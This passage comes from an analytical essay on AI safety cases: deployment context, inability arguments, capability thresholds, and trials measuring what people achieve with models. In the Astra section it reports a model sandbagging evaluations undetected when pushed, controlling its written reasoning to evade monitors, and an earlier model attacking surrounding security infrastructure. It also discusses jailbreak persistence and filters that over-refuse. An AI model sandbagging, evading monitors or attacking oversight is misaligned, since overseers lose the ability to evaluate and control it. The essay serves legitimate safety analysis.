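Whether the service is unfair to the valley also depends on what happens to the district's existing fire detection. Suppose the district has a watchtower whose lookouts report 60 of its fires each year. If the tower stays open, the satellite can only add to those 60. Valley residents gain less than everyone else, but they still gain, so the claim that no group bears only risk holds. Now suppose the province closes the tower to pay for the satellite service. The valley goes from 60 reported fires a year to 32, unless residents phone in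 the rest, and its taxpayers have helped to pay for a service that makes them less safe. The claim then fails, even though the satellite and its software haven't changed. The author could discover this only by finding out how each district detected fires before the satellite arrived.

The service's own records could entrench inequality. Suppose the valley is poorer than the rest of the province and already has fewer fire crews. It has 10% of the fires but only 32 of the 800 alerts, or 4%. If the authorities assign crews according to past alerts, the valley will lose crews because the satellite misses fires there, and the fires that nobody reports will burn longer. The author could support the claim about inequality by showing that the authorities assign crews using surveys of burned ground instead.

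These claims can lead back to requirements that engineers can test. The province might require that it learn of at least 60% of fires in every district, by satellite or other means. Retraining the neural network wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect network could identify only the 40 valley fires that the instrument acquires. The province would have to keep the tower, put cameras on the ridges or pay for another satellite. If the same money could protect many more people in a large town, the author would have to justify whichever choice the province made. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to understand and accept such trade-offs.

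A district is easy to check because it appears on a map. Habli and colleagues warn that lists of legally protected characteristics can be too coarse to reveal smaller groups whom a system treats badly. They describe a method that scores each item of data by how much it resembles the rest. The system is more likely to misclassify unusual items, so analysts look for features those items share and then collect or generate more data like them. For the wildfire network, this might reveal a problem with small fires on shaded slopes, which would affect the people who live nearby. But the method can only score existing data, and the instrument never acquired images of the 60 valley fires.

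### Whether this is still a safety case

Someone who prefers a narrower boundary could object that the safety case has become a general impact assessment. An assessment of the satellite service might cover the lookouts' jobs, the price of houses in areas with frequent alerts, and the privacy of landowners. If all of this went into the safety case, a regulator would have to search through it for the argument about people dying in fires. The author would never know when the case was complete. Worse, a good result on jobs might make up for a weak argument about safety.

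Supporters of including affected society argue that a safety case already has to show that a risk is acceptable, which depends on who bears it and who benefits. For this reason, Habli and colleagues put proportionality (whether a risk is reasonable given the benefits) in the justice argument. Suppose one version of a service exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year, while another exposes a thousand people to a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each version causes one expected death a year. A regulator might well accept the first and refuse the second, but couldn't distinguish them if the safety case gave only the total.

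This reply justifies including only some social effects. Closing the tower belongs in the safety case because it affects whether the valley's fire risk is acceptable. The lookouts' jobs don't affect that, so the author can leave them to an impact assessment. Privacy is less clear-cut. Habli and colleagues place it alongside safety in an argument explicitly about ethics as a whole, and a critic can reasonably say that this goes beyond a safety case. A company could cover privacy in a separate document and bring it into the safety case only where it affects a safeguard, as when a dressing robot's support team can't see camera images.

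The justice argument is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The province can list its districts and count its fires, but the developer of a language model may not know who reads the text its customers generate, let alone which readers that text harms. Such a developer would find it far simpler to argue that the model can't cause a particular harm, whoever uses it.

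## Can an AI model be safe on its own?

If a developer could show that its model can't cause a harm, whoever uses it, it wouldn't have to study millions of strangers. Some researchers think that nobody can establish safety by looking at a model alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm.
2. Whether a model's output leads to harm depends on the context, such as who asked for it, what they do with it and what stands in their way.
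3. A model doesn't fix its context. The same model can run in a hospital, a classroom or a fraudster's bedroom.
4. Therefore no model is safe in isolation.

The conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that "this model is safe" is an incomplete statement, like "this ladder is long enough" when nobody has said what the ladder is for. The premises support this reading. It could also mean that every model is unsafe, which requires the further premise that every model does unacceptable harm in some context. A program that only multiplies two-digit numbers is probably a counterexample. The premise is much more plausible for a large language model, but someone still has to argue for it one harm at a time.

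### Phishing emails are ordinary emails

The best-known version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open the attached file, and an honest colleague could write the same words. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model can refuse to write all phishing emails only if it refuses to write any emails.

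They find the same problem with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards.

A filter that judges one request at a time will therefore make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 requests to write an email comes from a phisher, and that a filter refuses 90% of these and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it refuses 90 from phishers and about 10,000 from everyone else.

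Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to identify afterwards from all of an account's requests, which may number in the hundreds. Suppose a certain kind of request is twice as common among phishers as among other users. One such request only raises the odds that its sender is a phisher from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If an account sends twenty in a row, and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and the probability that the sender is a phisher is then about 99%. A bank's marketing team might also send twenty in a row for an innocent reason, so a person should still look at the account before closing it.

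For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses do. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is wrong whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can still reasonably block all intimate images, since it loses little by refusing requests where the person did consent, but few people would accept a model that refused to write any emails.

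They also predicted that safeguards without enough context would block innocent requests, and developers have since run into this problem. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When it released Claude Opus 5.5 a month later, it sent most cybersecurity tasks to an older model. It also planned to give verified security professionals broader access (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). Verification lets the company know who is asking, which it often can't work out from the request.

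### Where to intervene and where to make the claim

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor go too far. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), he argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment. He thinks it is unhelpful to make blanket statements that rule out either option.

This is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say they don't consider work on models useless. O'Keefe's point is about where to put safeguards, whereas theirs is mainly about what a safety claim has to cover. Better brake pads improve one part of a car, but the claim that the car stops within 40 metres is about the whole car, its load and the road.

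*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models are able to do, supports both sides. It describes limits on the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system. Each has characteristic weaknesses when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. Measures inside the model matter most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. But they can also train the model further, which may undo those measures.

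### Reliability and safety

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on Leveson's work on system safety to reach a similar conclusion. Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025.

Dobbe objects to two of the glossary's definitions. One defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, to make an application. Dobbe calls this a technical subsystem, because it leaves out the users and everyone else involved. People who adopt the definition may overlook measures such as bans, work protocols and staff training.

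The glossary defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its examples include use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Dobbe finds this too focused on what the model produces, but he thinks the examples allow a broader view, since nefarious use requires a user and a high-stakes malfunction requires a setting. The report also doesn't consistently leave people out, since its description of system safety elsewhere includes organisational structures and human factors.

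Dobbe's other main criticism is that the report treats safety as reliability. A component is reliable if it consistently does what it is supposed to do, which an evaluator can measure by testing the component alone. Safety, however, depends on how the component interacts with everything around it.

High reliability isn't sufficient for safety. In Dobbe's example, people who want to persecute a minority can do more harm with a facial recognition system when it works more reliably.

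High reliability isn't necessary either. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews cope because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Suppose a forecast misses a storm on 1 flight in 20, and crews fail to avoid 1 missed storm in 10,000. An aircraft then flies into an unforecast storm on 1 flight in 200,000.

A forecast that missed half as many storms would halve this risk if the crews stayed equally alert. But they might come to trust the forecast and check less carefully. If they then failed to avoid 1 missed storm in 1,000, the risk would be

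0.025 × 0.001 = 0.000025,

or 1 flight in 40,000. The component would be twice as reliable, and flying would be five times as dangerous.

Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers derive a model's safety requirements from the wider system, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no particular system to start from. The developer also doesn't understand how a large model works well enough to rule out unsafe outputs. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe suggests, it may be better to build something simpler that engineers can analyse.

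"Oxymoron" is too strong. Dobbe gives good reasons why a developer must say which contexts its safety claim covers, but they don't show that the list has to be short. For example, manufacturers put 1.5-volt button cells in watches, toys and hearing aids, and a cell can't electrocute anyone who touches it, whatever their intentions. That is a true safety claim about a general-purpose component, though it covers only one kind of harm, since a child who swallows a cell can die.

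### Safe over a set of contexts

A definition makes the disagreement more exact. Choose a harm and a limit *L* on its risk. Let *K* be a set of contexts, where each context *k* specifies who uses the model, for what purpose, with which tools and safeguards, and against what outside defences. Let R(*M*, *k*) be the risk of that harm that the model *M* adds in context *k*. Then *M* is safe over *K* if

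R(*M*, *k*) < *L* for every *k* in *K*.

Saying only that "the model is safe" leaves out the harm, the limit and the set of contexts (*K*). A supplier's conditional guarantee is better because its conditions define *K*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if *K* includes both honest marketers and phishers, no model can write emails for the marketers and refuse the phishers. Dobbe argues that the developer of a general-purpose model hasn't specified *K* at all.

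Adding contexts to *K* never makes it easier to support the claim that the model is safe in all of them, since a single unsafe context refutes it. A developer can keep *K* small and ensure that people use the model only in those contexts, or it can argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm in any plausible context (an inability argument).

To see why this could work, suppose that without the model people attempt a certain kind of attack N₀ times a year and succeed with probability s₀. With the model these become N₁ and s₁. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

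N₁s₁ − N₀s₀ = N₁(s₁ − s₀) + (N₁ − N₀)s₀.

If the model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success, then s₁ = s₀ and the term N₁(s₁ − s₀) is zero however many attackers there are. The developer therefore needs no evidence about its users to support that part of the argument.

The term (N₁ − N₀)s₀ remains because the model may let people attack more often. Suppose a fraudster's messages fool 1 recipient in 1,000. If the fraudster uses a model to send 100,000 messages instead of 10,000, the number of victims rises from 10 to 100, even though the messages are no more convincing.

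### An inability argument for cyberattacks

An early detailed example comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They define inability strictly, as being incapable of something even without any safeguards. Their template for cyberattacks starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to test scores:

1. Separate conventional attacks from novel ones.
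2. Describe the conventional attacks as combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone with some technical knowledge but no expertise might find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the participant has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
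4. Find out how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks, and set a threshold. A score below it should mean that the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Test the model, using tools and extra training to bring out its full ability, and show that it stays below the threshold.

No team can test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues start with those that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with these, they think it is unlikely to be a serious concern for the rest. They use this reasoning to extend the results of a few tests to a very large *K*.

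That reasoning is weaker for expert attackers. A model might notice a subtle flaw but describe it in terms that a beginner couldn't use. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it assessed the risks of Claude Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, helping people develop chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of experts.

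The template also includes claims about the developer. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to monitor what happens after release, revise the safety case if necessary and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Even this inability argument therefore depends partly on what the company's managers decide.

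The template assumes without evidence that the team has considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks and every important reason a model might score below its true ability. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks, which the term (N₁ − N₀)s₀ represents, to future research.

### The user inside the threshold

Habli and colleagues object that capability thresholds already include assumptions about people. They cite a Google DeepMind threshold for whether a model could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. For this to end in harm, the non-expert has to want to hurt people and have the resources to use what the model provides. They conclude that the model can't produce harm on its own.

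Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons is also defined by a model's capability. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's safety policy, describes it as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model could therefore meet the threshold even if nobody wanted such a weapon.

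People with relevant skills sometimes use models in worrying ways. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

Habli and colleagues' objection only slightly weakens an inability argument, although they are right about what these thresholds measure. The developer makes inability harder to show by assuming an attacker with motive and resources. If the model wouldn't help that attacker, it is unlikely to help someone with the same skills but less determination or money.

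The objection matters much more once a model crosses the threshold. The developer then knows that its model could help a determined non-expert who has a laboratory, but not how many such people there are, whether suppliers would sell to them or whether the police would notice. It therefore can't use a high score to work out the risk in any particular context, although a low score can support a safety claim across a very wide range of contexts.

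### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument for Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. Such an argument has to rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

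OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop ways to exploit them "without human intervention", or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

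The objection about assumed users has less force here because no person has to guide the model. OpenAI considers two ways Astra could cause serious harm. A malicious person could use it for an attack, or the model could take unauthorised actions that nobody wanted. The context still matters because the model needs tools and access to a target.

OpenAI guards against misuse by combining trained refusals with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious activity. It also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky and limits who can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. In tests where people or programs tried to get the model to break its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

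However, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had, for illustration, an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success would be about 59% in 10 attempts and 89% in 25. A classifier might still catch the request, but a company would also want to watch accounts over time.

OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions. It gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but doesn't show that its true rate is zero. For example, if a model made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

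Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a problem with the monitoring. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When OpenAI pushed it to evade them, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI's result doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being pushed to, but it weakens future inability arguments, because a low score is now weaker evidence of low ability.

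Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also out of date. They expected developers not to look too hard for ways to use their own models in attacks, because a developer that found one would have to admit it had released a model that people could use for hacking. OpenAI has since looked for such uses, published what it found and restricted access.

### Different arguments for one model

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 used several kinds of argument. The CB-2 threshold in the table concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, whereas CB-1 concerns known ones.

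| Risk | Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 | What supports the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Treats the model as capable | Expanded biological safeguards |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Not capable | Weaknesses that limit how far the model can replace scarce experts |
| Cyberattacks | No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | This assessment, plus safeguards with a temporarily wider margin against misuse |
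| Catastrophe from misalignment | Low risk | Evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and measures to limit harm |

The inability argument still holds for CB-2, although producing the evidence takes a lot of expert work. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence about an earlier Claude model, pointed out that Anthropic's CB-2 finding depended heavily on evaluations that people have to carry out.

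A successor model can also invalidate such an argument quickly. Anthropic had judged that Sonnet 5 gave unskilled people only limited help, but it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its summary of the tests. The threshold may also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for novel weapons, so readers have to check which version a finding refers to.

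In the same report, Anthropic combines three kinds of argument about misalignment. The first is an inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The second is a trustworthiness argument, meaning that a model behaves well even where it could do harm. Here Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across many contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The third is a control argument, that measures around the models would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating the models' covert abilities.

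One result in the system card shows that testing the model alone can settle little. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the model was unsafe to release. Anthropic's case depends heavily on the safeguards, whereas OpenAI put more effort into training Astra itself to refuse.

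Relying on safeguards also changes *K*. If a model can't help with an attack, a stolen copy can't help either. But if the model could help and a company's classifiers prevent it, the safety claim covers only people who use the model through the company's service. The company then has to show that nobody else can get hold of the model. For this reason, OpenAI has isolated its internal systems more tightly and encrypts saved copies of its models.

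Some safeguards also depend on users. When Astra's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. Testing the model can't show whether users read what they approve, and the same is true of the RobotCorp engineers who review an agent's code.

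## What tests with people show that tests of the model do not

To learn what users do with a model's output, researchers have to give people the model and measure what they achieve with it. Weidinger and colleagues call this human-interaction evaluation. A safety case can then compare the model's own score on a task with the score of people using the model. Testing the model alone would be enough if the two scores always rose and fell together.

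### Medical decisions at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for health advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

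The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions.

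| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups didn't differ significantly on the level of care.

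In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of cases, well below their scores when tested alone. One reason is that users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

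More answers got lost between the model's reply and the user's decision. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, *r* the share of those in which the user then names one, and *u* the share of the remaining conversations in which the user names one anyway. The users' accuracy is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Averaged over the three models, *a* is about 0.686. Since accuracy was under 0.345, *r* was at most about 0.345 / 0.686 ≈ 0.50. So even if a better model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, at least about half of its users would still fail to name one, unless they also got better at recognising it. That is hard, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

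Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. The two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

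The study is limited because its participants weren't ill and its models date from 2024. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. OpenAI told CNA that it had phased out its model used in the study and that newer ones make far fewer mistakes, citing internal data. But this is another claim about the model, and the study mainly found that such claims didn't predict how users would do. One of the researchers, writing in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

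### Who the user is

A model helps other people much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a study that randomised 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a model. The students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did.

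Medical students probably know better than the public which details to type in and which suggestions to ignore, but training can't be the whole explanation. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Tests of a model alone don't show how people will weigh its advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) separates two mistakes. People may give the AI's opinion too little weight, or they may count the same evidence twice because they don't notice that the AI is relying on what they have already seen. In the data it analyses, AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. As a result, GPT-4o alone did better than people working with GPT-4o.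 With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, people working with the model did about as well as the model alone. Because the gap differs between models, a developer can't measure it once and subtract it from every later model's score.

Choosing clever users may not close the gap either. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment in which cognitive ability predicted how well people forecast alone but not how well they did with AI. Curiosity, humility and skill at taking another's perspective were better predictors of performance with AI. People who worked with the AI in one particular way did worse than both the AI alone and people without it, but there were only nine of them, so this result is tentative.

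Product design also matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a study that Google's health app offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. It compared an ordinary chatbot with agents that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the agents' users were more likely to feel prepared. Such agents could help with the missing information that Bean and colleagues found. But the study didn't measure people's decisions, and feeling prepared is a weak substitute for making a good one.

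### Beginners in a laboratory

When the user wants to do harm, the same gap between model and user means people are safer than the model's score suggests. Language models beat most experts on some biology tests, which has led to fears that they could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do practical work.

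The study had 153 participants from around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The language models were Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

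The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people did so with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, the models would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial can't rule out a large effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% to finish without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

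Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models therefore probably help somewhat, though much less than one might expect from their test scores.

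Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for the harder tasks, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while the other group increasingly saw not having them as a disadvantage.

Similar models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used several of the same models, so the physical work is a plausible reason for the difference, although the participants and scoring also differed.

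Most studies of this kind are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten people, and findings that range from no evidence of help to a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should give up on statistical power in such studies and describe how AI changes what beginners do, such as how they react to errors. These descriptions could help a developer design safeguards, but they couldn't show that a risk is below a numerical limit, which some safety cases have to do.

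### Persuading strangers

Testing how persuasive a model is requires human participants, because the test measures a change in their views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated how far they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

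The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI, they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for Save the Children. Each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

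The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on its speed and the length of its replies. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). A company building a chat product can set such a limit without retraining the model, so a claim about a model's persuasiveness has to specify the product's settings too.

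This research also comes closest to finding a measure of a model's output that predicts its effect on people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had lied. A developer that measured only how often its model is right would miss most of what made it persuasive.

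Counting claims takes little effort, so a developer might use the count to screen new models. The developer would first have to confirm that the relationship holds outside these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. All the participants had agreed to take part, and the median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much time from most voters. Someone assessing the risk to an election would need evidence about how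 often people have such conversations and how close to the vote they have them.

### Linking a score to a claim about use

A model's score can therefore understate or overstate a risk. Someone who relied on the medical models' scores would have expected people to make much better decisions than they did, and so would have underestimated the danger of bad advice. Biology tests would probably have led to overestimates of how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in a laboratory.

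A safety case needs evidence for the link between the model's test score and the outcome for users. Suppose a health service wants to claim that a chatbot's users seek emergency care when they need it. That claim depends on three narrower ones: users describe the important symptoms, the model then gives the right advice, and users follow it. An exam score supports only the second, and only for well-described cases. The other two are assumptions unless the health service has evidence for them, and Bean and colleagues give good reason to doubt both.

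The service might not need a new trial for every version. It could run one trial with several models, find a cheaper test that predicts the results, and use that test until the users or the product changed. But it would have to show that the cheaper test works. In the medical study, Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. This reversal could be chance, since the margins of error are about 6 points each way, and three models are too few to establish a reliable ranking anyway.

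### Slow trials and upper bounds

Defenders of model testing reply that developers can't wait for trials with people. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session, and developers have since released much more capable models. Each trial also covers few situations. The medical study used ten scenarios in one country, and the biology trial took place in one laboratory. A developer can run thousands of test questions on a new model in a few days and repeat them after every change.

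They can also argue that a model's score sets an upper bound on what people can achieve with its help. An inability argument relies on this claim, and it needs no trial with people if the bound is low enough.

The results of Zhang and colleagues mostly fit this argument. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. But on a test of human pathogens, the novices scored 0.413, slightly above the models' average of 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

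Those exceptions are less damaging than they look. The written test results came from only ten people, and a few of them found Humanity's Last Exam questions posted in full online. The models also answered from a single prompt, while the novices could search the web and compare several models. Testing a model with those tools, several attempts and an expert's help would give a fairer upper bound. A developer who tests it with less can't assume that a determined user won't do better.

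Even a sound upper bound is useful only when it is low. The medical models' average of 94.9% for naming conditions was a correct upper bound on what their users achieved, but it didn't show that the users would score under 34.5%. An upper bound also helps only with claims about misuse, where the developer has to show that people can't do too much with the model. A health service has to show that people will do well enough, so it needs a lower bound on their results, which a test of the model alone can't provide.

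A trial with people doesn't give an upper bound on risk either. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools or more practised users could change it. When assessing misuse, it makes sense for a developer to test the model first, with as much help as an attacker could plausibly get, and to run trials with people if the score is too high to rule out harm. If the model can carry out an attack without a person, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a trial with users adds little. For models that give advice to the public, Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release, and their results support this.

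These trials mostly tested individuals who had no manager or colleagues to answer to. A nurse using the same chatbot on a short-staffed ward might check its advice less carefully than a volunteer, or might have a colleague who catches the mistake. A hospital can't learn which is more likely from volunteers at home, so it has to study its own wards and their incident records.

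## What hazard analyses and incidents show about organisations

To justify the extra work, a wider boundary should reveal causes of harm that people miss when they look only at the technology. Researchers have tested something close to this by analysing the same system with STPA and with an older method, and comparing the lists of hazards. Incidents are a different kind of evidence, because investigators can ask where each contributing factor lay.

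*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues for using STPA on AI. It treats safety as a property of the whole system and criticises analysing the model, the development team and the user separately. Studies are needed to show whether analysts find more problems this way, but most so far have addressed a slightly different question.

### Two analyses of one braking system

Analysts using the older methods mostly look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides a system into components, lists the ways each could fail and works out the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

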